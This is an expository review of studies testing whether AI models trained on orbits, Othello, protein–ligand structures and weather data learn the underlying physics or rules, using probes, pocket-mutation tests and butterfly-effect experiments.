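Learning to predict Othello moves made the transformer worse at telling boards apart. Vafa and colleagues suspected that it had learned to group boards by their legal next moves, since two different boards can allow the same ones. Its scores support this, at 0.46 for distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. A network that only has to predict the next move gains little from separating boards that allow the same moves.

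The scores also depend on the fine-tuning setup. With 10 examples per dataset instead of 100, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing it. With 500 examples, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. None of these settings brought both scores close to 1, so the main finding holds at each setting.

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the probe scores predict how well the networks do on new tasks. They fine-tuned the networks to answer new questions about the Othello board, such as which player has more pieces. Networks with better probe scores generally did better, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the question, though the comparison included only a handful of networks.

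### Why two positions can be better than a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for design choices that might explain the orbit result, starting with how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighboring bins were no more related than those for distant bins. After training, the best linear prediction of the true coordinates from the network's representations of these symbols had an R² of only 0.86. Calculating a force requires the distance, which in turn requires accurate positions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might have stored the positions in a more complicated form.

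The researchers replaced the symbols with ordinary numbers. This let small errors build up when the network used its own predictions as inputs, so planets fell into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. But the network still had no precise representation of the force until the researchers also shortened its context, the number of past positions it receives.

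Newton's laws determine a planet's acceleration from its current position, so the next position follows from the last two:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. Take a circular orbit of radius 1 with a time step of 0.2, in units where the star's pull at that distance is 1. The straight line misses the next position by 0.040, while the full formula misses it by about 0.0001. Using earlier positions as well would barely improve the prediction. A network that receives only two positions can therefore predict much more accurately by computing something like the force.

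A network that receives 100 positions can also fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. Liu and colleagues tested for both possibilities with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activity that researchers fit to a quantity to see whether the network represents it in a simple form. The table gives the approximate R² for each.

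| Past positions received | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Both networks learned to predict the next position from the same kind of data, so neither the data nor sequence prediction in itself prevents a transformer from representing forces. But the network with the longer context made more accurate long-range predictions, because fitting many points averages out noise. Anyone who chose between the two by the accuracy of those predictions would have picked the one that represents forces less precisely.

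Liu and colleagues' fix may not work on the original problem, in which Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same gravitational pull. Two positions reveal a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so a network would need at least three to infer how strongly the star pulls.

Liu and colleagues also chose a context length of two because they knew the form of Newton's law. A scientist studying an unknown mechanism wouldn't know what length to choose, and the length that gave the best predictions would have been the wrong one. Similarly, in earlier work that Vafa and colleagues cite, a different kind of network recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

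### How the training task can hide a rule

Changing the information a network predicts from can matter as much as changing its design. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested whether networks learn general rules from individual moves between numbered states. In one of their artificial worlds, a move right always undoes a move left. If a network learns that left leads from state 2 to state 1, it should be able to infer that right leads from 1 to 2, even if that move never appeared in training.

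Networks trained in the usual way received each state along a path and predicted the next one. They made under 1% of such inferences correctly. Detkov and Thomson then trained networks on the same paths but gave them only the starting state and the list of moves, hiding the states in between. Average accuracy rose to 96% for three kinds of rule. Accuracy improved in transformers and in two other families of network, so the failure wasn't specific to transformers.

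They found a similar effect in language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Models fine-tuned on text that skipped the middle person in a family relationship ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera") later inferred relationships of this kind 81% of the time, while models fine-tuned on text that named the middle person never did. But in smaller language models, neither version of the training data led the models to infer that someone's parent has that person as a child. In the artificial worlds, neither version taught networks that repeating one move several times returns to the start.

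These networks all predicted sequences too. Withholding information helped in both studies because it made shortcuts harder to use. A network with 100 past positions can fit an ellipse without computing a force, and a network that receives every intermediate state can memorize each move separately.

### Whether fine-tuning erases what the model knew

The inductive bias probe changes the network it is testing. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this can destroy the knowledge researchers are looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of extracting forces from the same transformer, using 50 test sets with conditions outside its training data.

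| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Linear probe on the raw positions, without the network | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, the network's internal activity carried less information about the planet's speed and its distance from the star. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. Vafa and colleagues used data like this in one exercise, where they fine-tuned on our own solar system. But by their description, the stars in the experiment that produced the five formulas ranged from half to five times the Sun's mass, so narrow data may not explain that failure.

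Internò and colleagues also report recovering Newton's inverse-square law from the unchanged network, but the evidence is weak. Of the three formulas they list from symbolic regression, only one contains 1/r², and it also has leftover sine terms. Another, 1/(1/r + 1.16), describes a pull that gets stronger as the planet moves away. Symbolic regression was no more stable here than in the study they criticize.

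Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, all the networks tested predicted poorly, and linear probes found almost no trace of the gas's internal energy. Full fine-tuning still produced a correlation of 0.71 with that energy. The network had presumably learned the new task during fine-tuning.

Whether this counts against the inductive bias probe depends on what the probe is being used to find out. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, which includes the way it adapts to new data. A scientist who plans to fine-tune a model for a new problem needs to know how it behaves afterwards, and knowledge that fine-tuning erases won't help. But a bad result after fine-tuning is only weak evidence about what the original network had learned.

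*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) gives another reason not to infer missing knowledge from bad behavior. Beckmann and colleagues reexamined a transformer that Vafa and others had trained on routes through Manhattan. The street map implied by its routes was tangled, which suggested that the model hadn't learned the real one. But Beckmann and colleagues could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its internal activity with at least 90% accuracy.

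Most illegal turns happened when the network's signal for the taxi's current location became weak, typically on long trips when the destination was still far away. Strengthening the signal prevented many of them. The network also represented intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways, which fits the Othello result.

Linear probes also have weaknesses, which affect the conclusions of both Liu and colleagues and Internò and colleagues. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrated this with a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They built a model that stored the cart's state perfectly but predicted its changes with added errors. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, while the model's control of the pole got worse, so finding the force in a network with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it to predict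 orbits. When they scrambled the state in a reversible way, linear probes did poorly even though all the information was still there, so a network may still contain the force when a probe fails to find it.

### A test for mechanisms that someone has already proposed

A researcher has to propose a state before running the inductive bias probe, a limitation that Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. They could test for Newton's mechanics because physicists already knew it, and they had to think of the legal-moves explanation before they could test it on Othello. Linear probes have the same limitation, since someone has to decide which quantity to look for.

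For an unsolved problem, the proposal could come from an AI agent's written explanation. Passing the probe would then show that the network's predictions depend on the quantities the agent named, but not that nature works that way, since the network may be wrong.

Different mechanisms can also share the same states. Around a star of known mass, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa. Two planets are therefore in the same state under Kepler's description exactly when they are under Newton's. The two scores for respecting and distinguishing state depend only on which planets share a state, so they could not be used to tell the descriptions apart.

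The force experiment is more specific because the network must predict a quantity that belongs to Newton's account. Vafa and colleagues' transformer failed, but this doesn't show whether it had learned Kepler's ellipses or neither description. Fine-tuning it to predict the shape of each ellipse from the same number of examples would help settle this.

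## Removing the claimed cause to see whether the prediction changes

Researchers can also test a trained model without fine-tuning it, by removing the supposed cause from its input. If the prediction stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that cause.

Biologists have applied this test to models that predict how a protein holds a small molecule, called a ligand. A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in the protein. Several forces keep the ligand in place, including the attraction between opposite charges and weaker links called hydrogen bonds. The ligand can't enter if other atoms already fill the pocket.

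A co-folding model takes a protein's amino acid sequence and a ligand's chemical structure and predicts the positions of all their atoms. It learns to do this mostly from structures measured in laboratories. The output includes no explanation, but a ligand placed in a pocket implies that something there holds it.

On one standard test, AlphaFold 3, a co-folding model from Google DeepMind, placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (Å) of their measured positions, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. Two ångströms is about 1.3 times the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. The model could be making these precise predictions from something like the real forces, or from having learned which kinds of ligand sit where in which kinds of protein.

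### Destroying the pocket

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in four models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, which supplies energy for many reactions in cells. Positively charged amino acids in CDK2's binding pocket hold on to ATP's negatively charged tail.

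Amino acids differ in their side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the protein's backbone. The researchers picked the 11 amino acids whose side chains come within 3.5 Å of ATP and replaced them in three ways:

- They changed all 11 to glycine, whose side chain is a single hydrogen atom. This removes the side chains that held ATP.
- They changed all 11 to phenylalanine, whose bulky, oily rings should fill the pocket.
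- They changed each one to an amino acid with very different size and polarity. For example, positively charged lysine became glycine, and small serine would become tryptophan, the largest amino acid.

With the normal protein, the models' errors ranged from 0.2 Å for AlphaFold 3 to 2.2 Å for RoseTTAFold All-Atom. After the change to glycine, all four still placed ATP in the same pocket in much the same way. With phenylalanine, some shifted ATP, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside the pocket. Several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The models also kept ATP in the pocket with the dissimilar amino acids, although Boltz-1 and Chai-1 stacked part of it against a new tryptophan, which is a realistic interaction.

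All four models had trained on the structure of CDK2 with ATP, so they might have memorized it. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an inhibitor bound to the protein MEK1, a structure that none of the models had trained on. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 predicted the inhibitor's position correctly and kept nearly the same position after each of the three changes. RoseTTAFold All-Atom predicted the wrong position even for the normal protein. Having memorized this exact structure can't explain the result, though the models may have learned where inhibitors usually sit in related proteins.

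The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes of a protein and a ligand. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 78% were within 2 Å of the measured position for the normal proteins. After the changes, 42% to 52% were, depending on the type of replacement. If all of those had also been correct before the changes, then between 54% and 67% of the correct predictions stayed correct after the pocket was destroyed. The pocket does affect AlphaFold 3's predictions, since the share would otherwise have stayed at 78%. But more than half of the correct predictions didn't depend on the amino acids touching the ligand.

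### Changing the ligand, and checking what should happen

Masters and colleagues also altered the ligand without changing the protein. In one series they added methyl groups (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) to glucose, one at a time. Each addition removes a hydrogen bond that glucose could form with its pocket and makes the molecule bulkier. In another series they replaced ATP's negative tail with groups carrying one, two or three positive charges, which the positively charged pocket should repel.

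All of these tests assume that the real ligand would leave. Nobody made the altered proteins or ligands and measured them, so the researchers checked the assumption with physical simulations. They used funnel metadynamics, which pushes a ligand in and out of the pocket to estimate how likely it is to be in its original position.

| Change | Simulated probability of the original position | What the models predicted |
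|---|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP, unchanged | 0.61 | All four found the position |
| Pocket all glycine | 0.42 | All four kept ATP there |
| Pocket all phenylalanine | 0.00 | Some shifted ATP, but stayed biased toward the pocket |
| Pocket of dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | ATP stayed in the pocket |
| Glucose, unchanged | 0.91 | All four found the pocket |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 0.81 | Chai-1 moved it out, and the others barely changed |
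| Glucose with two methyl groups | 0.06 | Chai-1 kept it out, and the others responded gradually |
| ATP with a tail charge of +1 | 0.00 | All four barely changed |
| ATP with a tail charge of +3 | 0.00 | AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out |

The simulations weaken the glycine result. ATP still has a 42% chance of being in its original position in the glycine pocket, compared with 61% in the normal pocket, so a model that keeps it there isn't making an obvious mistake. Masters and colleagues explain that nothing blocks ATP's way in and that it still touches the protein's backbone, so deleting the side chains removed only part of what holds it. The phenylalanine and dissimilar pockets are much better tests because the simulated probability fell to zero in both.

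The simulations also change the interpretation of the glucose series, because they show that glucose with one methyl group should usually stay bound. Masters and colleagues credit Chai-1 with responding as expected to the first methyl group, but the three models that barely moved the glucose were closer to the simulated result, so a changed prediction isn't automatically a correct one. Chai-1 was right from the second methyl group onward. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the molecule out more slowly and left it nearby, and Boltz-1 was the slowest.

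The zeros for ATP's altered tail are less clear than they look, because the researchers counted a ligand as bound only if the whole molecule, including the new tail, was within 2 Å of its original position. A molecule with its ring in the pocket and its tail turned away would not count as bound, and AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 put the most highly charged version in roughly that position.

The simulations are also models that use approximate formulas for the forces between atoms, and they are probably too short to show whether CDK2 would keep its shape with 11 amino acids replaced. But their results are calculated from those forces, while the co-folding models were trained on known structures, so the two methods are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

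### What the mutation leaves in place

A co-folding model usually uses more than the sequence a user enters. It searches databases for related proteins and aligns their sequences, which helps reveal the shape they share. It may also use templates, which are measured structures of similar proteins. CDK2 has 298 amino acids, so a version with 11 replacements still closely resembles its relatives. Masters and colleagues think the search very likely returns the same alignment and templates as it does for the original protein. In that case, they removed the pocket from one input but left traces of it in the others.

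This explanation doesn't make the predictions more useful to someone who wants to know what a mutation does. But it changes what the failure shows about the network, because the network may have received strong evidence that the pocket was still there.

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) also tested what trained models had learned, but they made much larger changes and looked at the shape of the protein itself, without a ligand. They took 200 proteins from after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff and replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 70% of the amino acids in each. They chose replacements meant to do as much damage as possible, such as a large polar amino acid for a small oily one, and favored positions in the middle of the chain, which are more likely to be in the protein's core.

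The researchers compared each AlphaFold 3 prediction with the model's prediction for the normal protein, using a score from 0 to 1 where above 0.5 usually means the same overall fold. With 40% of the amino acids replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same fold, on average, for single-chain proteins. For proteins with several chains, it did so in over 40% of cases. Most single-chain proteins also kept their predicted fold after the researchers deleted 10% of their amino acids. The surfaces where chains touch were more sensitive. With 20% of the amino acids replaced, about half of these surfaces no longer matched the original prediction.

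Feldman and colleagues ran these tests without templates. At first they kept each normal protein's alignment when they replaced amino acids, which might have kept the predictions from changing. They then repeated the tests with a new alignment for every mutant, and the predictions changed slightly less, so reusing the old alignments didn't cause the result. A new search may still find many of the same relatives, though, so the alignment could be determining the predicted fold in both cases.

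A comparison with ESMFold, which predicts structures without an alignment, supports this possibility. ESMFold's predictions changed far more than AlphaFold 3's when 20% to 40% of the amino acids were replaced. For one protein at the 40% level, the similarity score was 0.75 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.29 for ESMFold. But the two models also differ in how they were trained, and ESMFold is less accurate on normal proteins. Feldman and colleagues don't claim that ESMFold's larger changes are correct.

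Nobody measured these mutants either. Natural proteins can differ in most of their amino acids and still share a fold, so a large number of changes doesn't by itself prove that a protein should lose its shape. Feldman and colleagues answer that evolution has weeded out the combinations that don't fold, while they deliberately chose harmful replacements. They accept that a few proteins might tolerate the smaller changes, but think this is very unlikely to explain the pattern across 200 proteins. Their argument is reasonable at 40% but much weaker at 5%.

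They also tested 15 proteins that can switch between different folds, where more was known about the correct answer. They directed mutations at regions that earlier experiments had linked to the switch, but AlphaFold 3's predictions mostly kept the original fold until 40% of the amino acids had changed. Those experiments show that the regions matter, but not what shape each new mutant would take.

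Templates can cause the opposite problem. *Template Bias in AlphaFold 3 Impedes Analysis of Point Mutations* found that changing even one amino acid can lead AlphaFold 3 to find or rank different templates. Its predictions for the normal and mutated proteins may then differ because they started from different reference structures. Anyone running a removal test with templates switched on should check that both runs used the same ones before attributing a changed prediction to the mutation.

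### Whether a model can report that nothing binds

The correct answer for a destroyed pocket may be that the ligand doesn't bind anywhere. AlphaFold 3 can't give that answer directly, because it has to place every molecule in its input. In that case any placement would be wrong, including one elsewhere on the protein's surface, so the model can only report low confidence in the placement it gives.

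Confidence scores respond to damage, but not reliably. In tests by Feldman and colleagues, AlphaFold 3's average score fell from 0.73 with 5% of amino acids replaced to 0.62 with 20% replaced, still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a confident prediction. At 40%, the score dropped below the threshold while the predicted fold of single-chain proteins stayed mostly unchanged, so a user who checked both would have had some warning. The score was less helpful for ligands, since Masters and colleagues found that the share of ligands that stayed in place after the pocket was destroyed hardly depended on confidence.

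*Boltz-2* describes a successor to Boltz-1 that allows a more direct test because it also predicts how tightly a ligand binds, including whether binding is weak. In *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)*, Adury, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) used the model to rank known binders and non-binders of the protein JAK2. They then replaced key amino acids in the binding pocket with alanine, which is small, with phenylalanine, or with amino acids of opposite polarity and charge. Without a working pocket, known binders should rank no higher than other molecules.

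With the normal protein, the top 30% of Boltz-2's ranking contained about 96% of the binders. With the alanine pocket it contained about 66%, and across the three altered pockets the figure ranged from roughly 45% to 75%. A random ranking would have put 30% of the binders in the top 30%. The fall from 96% to 66% is a clear drop, although Adury and colleagues, who report these figures, describe the alanine result as nearly identical to the original. Much of the ranking still remained intact with the altered pockets, so some of the ranking probably came from features of the ligands or the rest of the protein.

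These figures depend only on the order of the molecules. Boltz-2 could have predicted much weaker binding for every molecule without changing that order. The test therefore shows that Boltz-2 can rank the molecules without a working pocket, but not that it predicted they would bind.

If laboratories have measured a mutation's effect, researchers can compare a model's prediction with the measurement rather than with a guess at the right answer. *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* (Suenaga and Okimoto, 2026) used mutations that make drugs less effective against cancer-related proteins. Boltz-2's predicted changes in potency tracked the measured changes well, with a correlation of 0.72. It usually predicted the right direction but greatly underestimated large effects.

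| Mutation and drug | Measured loss of potency | Predicted loss of potency |
|---|---|---|
| T315I in ABL1, dasatinib | about 2,100-fold | about 63-fold |
| T315I in ABL1, ponatinib | about 5-fold | about 3-fold |
| C797S added to T790M in EGFR, osimertinib | about 850-fold | about 11-fold |

Boltz-2 correctly predicted that the same ABL1 mutation would weaken dasatinib far more than ponatinib. A model that ignored the mutation couldn't have predicted this difference. However, these mutations are well known to doctors and researchers, and Suenaga and Okimoto could not rule out that some of the measurements were in Boltz-2's training data, so the model may have learned the effects from published results rather than inferred them.

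Ngo, Carraway and colleagues (2026), in *BoltzOmics*, tested Boltz-2 on four other drug-related proteins. Its predicted potencies correlated with laboratory values at up to 0.76 for normal proteins and 0.60 for mutants. The mutant figure is harder to interpret than Suenaga and Okimoto's because it is based on potencies instead of changes in potency. A model could make the same predictions with and without each mutation and still do fairly well if it predicted higher potencies for drugs that are generally strong.

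A prediction can depend on both memorized patterns and physical regularities. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) sampled the structures that Boltz-2 can generate for a given protein, including rare ones. The model produced realistic changes of shape, but was biased toward shapes close to those in its training data. Hasyim concluded that it had learned some physics and memorized some structures. This combination would also explain why Boltz-2's predictions change in the right direction when a protein is mutated, but by too little.

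### Accurate predictions for ligands that do bind

A model can fail the mutation test and still be very useful for normal proteins. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested three models on Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. They had unpublished measurements of how 551 ligands sit in Mac1, and 489 of these were clear enough to score. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their measured positions, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. DOCK3.7, a docking program that fits ligands into a fixed protein structure using approximate physical forces, placed 40%.

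AlphaFold 3 did about as well on ligands unlike any it had trained on. But it had other help, since up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 molecules were public before the models' training cutoffs. The new ligands also fell into only four main chemical families.

AlphaFold 3 often placed a ligand correctly while getting the protein around it wrong. In 19 cases the ligand had caused part of Mac1's backbone to flip, and AlphaFold 3 predicted four of those flips. In another 20 cases a loop had moved by about 8 Å, and it predicted none of the movements. AlphaFold 3 evidently doesn't need to predict the protein's response correctly to place the ligand correctly.

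These results are compatible with the mutation tests because every Mac1 ligand binds in the same pocket, so a bias toward the known pocket does no harm there. The bias becomes a problem when some of the molecules don't bind, as is usual in a search for new drugs.

Kim and colleagues also tested that situation, using molecules that docking programs had picked for three other proteins and that laboratories had then tested. The table shows how often each score ranks a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

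| Protein | Binders among molecules tested | DOCK3.7 | Boltz-2 affinity | AlphaFold 3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 201 of 506 | 79% | 84% | 56% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 205 of 541 | about 71% | about 71% | 46% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 247 of 1,293 | 77% | 68% | 61% |

AlphaFold 3's confidence poorly predicted whether a molecule binds, which fits its behavior with destroyed binding pockets. However, AlphaFold 3 isn't designed to predict binding strength. Boltz-2's affinity prediction is designed for that and did about as well as docking, which is roughly 10,000 times faster. The comparison somewhat favors docking, because docking had selected most of these molecules.

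Boltz-2 was more useful for comparing ligands already known to bind. Its predicted potencies for 202 Mac1 ligands had a correlation of 0.6 with measured potencies, compared with about 0.2 for docking. The raw predictions overestimated potency, with an average error of 1.6 kcal/mol, compared with 0.93 for guessing the average potency every time. After Kim and colleagues rescaled the predictions to fit the measurements, the error fell to about 0.7.

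AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 also tended to misplace the same ligands. Their errors had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.45 for AlphaFold 3 and docking. A chemist who wants a second opinion on AlphaFold 3's prediction would therefore learn more from docking than from Chai-1, even though docking is less accurate.

When a compound is already known to bind a well-studied protein, AlphaFold 3 predicts well how it sits in the pocket. If a patient's tumor has a new mutation in that pocket, the same prediction is poor evidence that the drug will still work, because AlphaFold 3 might have put the drug there even if the mutation stopped it from binding. Boltz-2 may indicate whether the mutation weakens binding, but it would take a laboratory measurement to show by how much.

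## Accurate weather forecasts from models that fail physical tests

Like AlphaFold 3, AI weather models predict well but fail physical tests, and the evidence on both points is better for the weather models. Forecasters learn within days how accurate a prediction was, and physics-based models show what should happen when a tester changes the starting conditions. The AI models don't write explanations, so the tests concern what the models have learned.

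In September, Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that Google DeepMind's hurricane model had predicted the year's storm tracks better than any other publicly available model and better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. In early October, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. According to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, conventional models had first predicted that it would head toward southeastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the forecasts can give an extra day of warning. The physical tests below used other models, including DeepMind's GraphCast and GenCast, so they don't directly show how the hurricane model would perform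 on them.

A conventional weather model solves equations for the motion and heat of the air, but most AI weather models contain no such equations. Developers train a network on about 40 years of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere a fixed number of hours ahead, often 6 or 24, and each prediction becomes the input for the next. The transformer in the orbit experiment also learned by predicting the next step, and it predicted positions accurately but forces incorrectly.

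### How to test for the butterfly effect

Small differences grow in any chaotic system. In the simplest kind of chaos, they grow at the same rate however small they are, so each tenfold cut in the starting error extends the useful forecast by the same amount. Simulations with physics-based models indicate that in the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster, so each further cut adds less time. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, although people often use the term for chaos in general. This table uses made-up numbers to show the difference.

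| Starting error cut to | Extra days with simple chaos | Extra days with the butterfly effect |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 4 | 4 |
| A hundredth | 8 | 6 |
| A thousandth | 12 | 7 |
| Almost nothing | No limit | Just under 8 |

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes three stages by which two almost identical weather simulations diverge. Tiny differences first grow where warm, moist air rises and forms storms, and within 6 to 12 hours the simulations have completely different clouds. Waves and outflowing air then spread the differences to the larger circulation around the storms. Finally, the differences grow until, after about two weeks, even planet-sized weather patterns no longer match.

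To test a model, researchers run it several times from starting states that differ slightly, then repeat the exercise with smaller and smaller differences. They measure how fast the winds in the runs diverge, using the difference kinetic energy,

½ × (variance of the east–west wind + variance of the north–south wind),

where the variances are taken across the runs and averaged over the area. If the butterfly effect is present, the smallest differences should grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. If only simple chaos is present, the growth rate should be the same for all of them.

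Selz and Craig first gave an AI model this test in a 2023 pilot study of Pangu-Weather, one of the first AI models to slightly outperform the leading physics-based one. When starting states differed only slightly, Pangu-Weather's errors grew far too slowly, which implied that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. In 2026 they tested six AI models and compared them with ICON, a German physics-based model. Every run started from 26 June 2021, when there were strong storms over North America, and the starting states differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty.

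None of the six reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed neither the fast early growth of small errors nor any limit to prediction. Others seemed to show both, but the growth came from numerical noise, and for some models it depended on whether they ran on a graphics chip or an ordinary processor. Changing the processor is a preserving variation, since it changes nothing about the atmosphere. Without this variation, a tester might have credited these models with some of the right physics.

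A model can fail this test and still forecast well. An earlier estimate cited by Selz and Craig suggests that the butterfly effect dominates only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of their current size. Today's errors are large enough to start in the third stage, where errors grow at similar rates in AI and physics-based models.

### Predicting yesterday's weather

The six models varied in size and design, so Selz and Craig suspected that the models' training data caused the failure. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, partly by training networks to predict the weather backward.

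Running the atmosphere's equations backward should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy detail. Heat in a metal bar is a simpler example. Suppose the temperature varies along the bar in ripples 10 centimeters long, which fade to a tenth of their strength in an hour. Halving the length of the ripples quadruples their decay rate, so 5-centimeter ripples shrink by a factor of 10⁴ in the same hour, and 2.5-centimeter ripples by 10¹⁶. Calculating the temperatures an hour earlier means multiplying by those factors, which also multiplies any measurement errors, and the errors at the shortest lengths soon swamp the answer.

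Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018. One predicted the weather 24 hours later, and the other predicted the weather 24 hours earlier. They scored both on how well they predicted the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 kilometers up. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from normal for the date, and meteorologists conventionally count a forecast as useful while this correlation stays above 0.6. The forward network's score stayed above 0.6 for 9.1 days and the backward network's for 6.5 days.

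Both networks failed the butterfly test in the same way. Their errors grew at a rate that did not depend on their starting size. In physics-based calculations, errors would grow much faster backward in time than forward.

A network's skill at predicting past weather doesn't by itself show that it has learned bad physics. Someone who sees a weather front over Ohio and knows it has been moving east can say roughly where it was yesterday. The backward network makes a similar estimate. It was trained only on realistic weather, so it estimates an earlier state that fits the present one. When the equations are run backward instead, tiny errors can lead to states that never occur.

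The gap between 9.1 and 6.5 days also suggests that the networks retained part of the atmosphere's one-way behavior. The gap was proportionally largest in the tropics, where storms and mixing are stronger, as expected if irreversible processes caused it. It was larger still in networks trained on PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. PlaSim's output contains no corrections from observations, so those in ERA5 can't fully explain the gap.

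### Restoring the missing detail

ERA5 doesn't resolve individual clouds, and a network that predicts 24 hours ahead sees nothing of what happens in between. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this loss of small or fast detail coarse-graining. They couldn't restore the missing detail to ERA5, so they used Lorenz 96, a set of equations that behaves like a miniature atmosphere. It has eight slow variables, X, which represent large-scale weather, and 32 fast variables, Y, attached to each of them. With the settings they used, the equations are

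dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (the sum of the 32 Y's attached to Xᵢ)

dYⱼ/dt = −100Yⱼ₊₁(Yⱼ₊₂ − Yⱼ₋₁) − 10Yⱼ + Xᵢ.

The products pass energy between neighboring variables, and 20 is a constant push. The terms −Xᵢ and −10Yⱼ act like friction, which is ten times stronger for the fast variables. The last term in each equation connects the slow and fast variables.

The researchers trained 12 networks with the same design and the same measure of error. Half predicted forward in time and half predicted backward. Some received only the slow variables, and others received all 264. The networks used time steps equivalent to 36 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours of weather.

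Like the real AI weather models, networks trained on only the slow variables at 6-hour steps forecast well, predicted the past with some skill and showed no butterfly effect. In networks trained on all the variables at 36-minute steps, the backward predictions blew up and tiny errors grew rapidly, much as they do when a computer solves the equations. But the forward network's forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

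The growth rates suggest why. The table converts them into the time a tiny error in the slow variables takes to double.

| Source of the forecast | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| The actual equations | 3.8 hours |
| Network with all variables, 36-minute steps | 3.1 hours |
| Network with slow variables only, 36-minute steps | 27 hours |
| Network with slow variables only, 6-hour steps | 30 hours |

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both the accuracy of the forecasts and the missing butterfly effect to coarse data. In the real system, errors grow quickly through small, fast processes. A network trained on data too coarse to show those processes can still learn their average effect on large-scale weather, such as how much a region of storms typically warms the air around it. Its forecasts then include that average effect without the errors that individual storms would introduce.

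The experiments also count against two other explanations. One is that networks trained to minimize average error blur their forecasts and so lose the small differences that should grow. All 12 Lorenz networks were trained this way, but those with complete data showed rapid growth, while weather models that blur much less still failed the test. The other is that the problem comes from how ERA5 blends observations into a model. Networks trained on coarse data from PlaSim and Lorenz 96, which involve no such blending, failed too.

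The seven-fold loss of accuracy is harder to interpret. The network with all the variables was already less accurate after a single step, before errors had time to grow. Its average error in the slow variables after 36 minutes was 0.038, compared with 0.0056 for the network that was given only the slow variables. The complete state in principle determines the next one exactly, and the actual equations, started from exact values, would forecast this system almost perfectly. The network with more information had therefore learned its task less well, and its worse forecasts may come partly from errors caused by a poor fit, which then grew at a realistic rate.

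### Shorter steps in a real weather model

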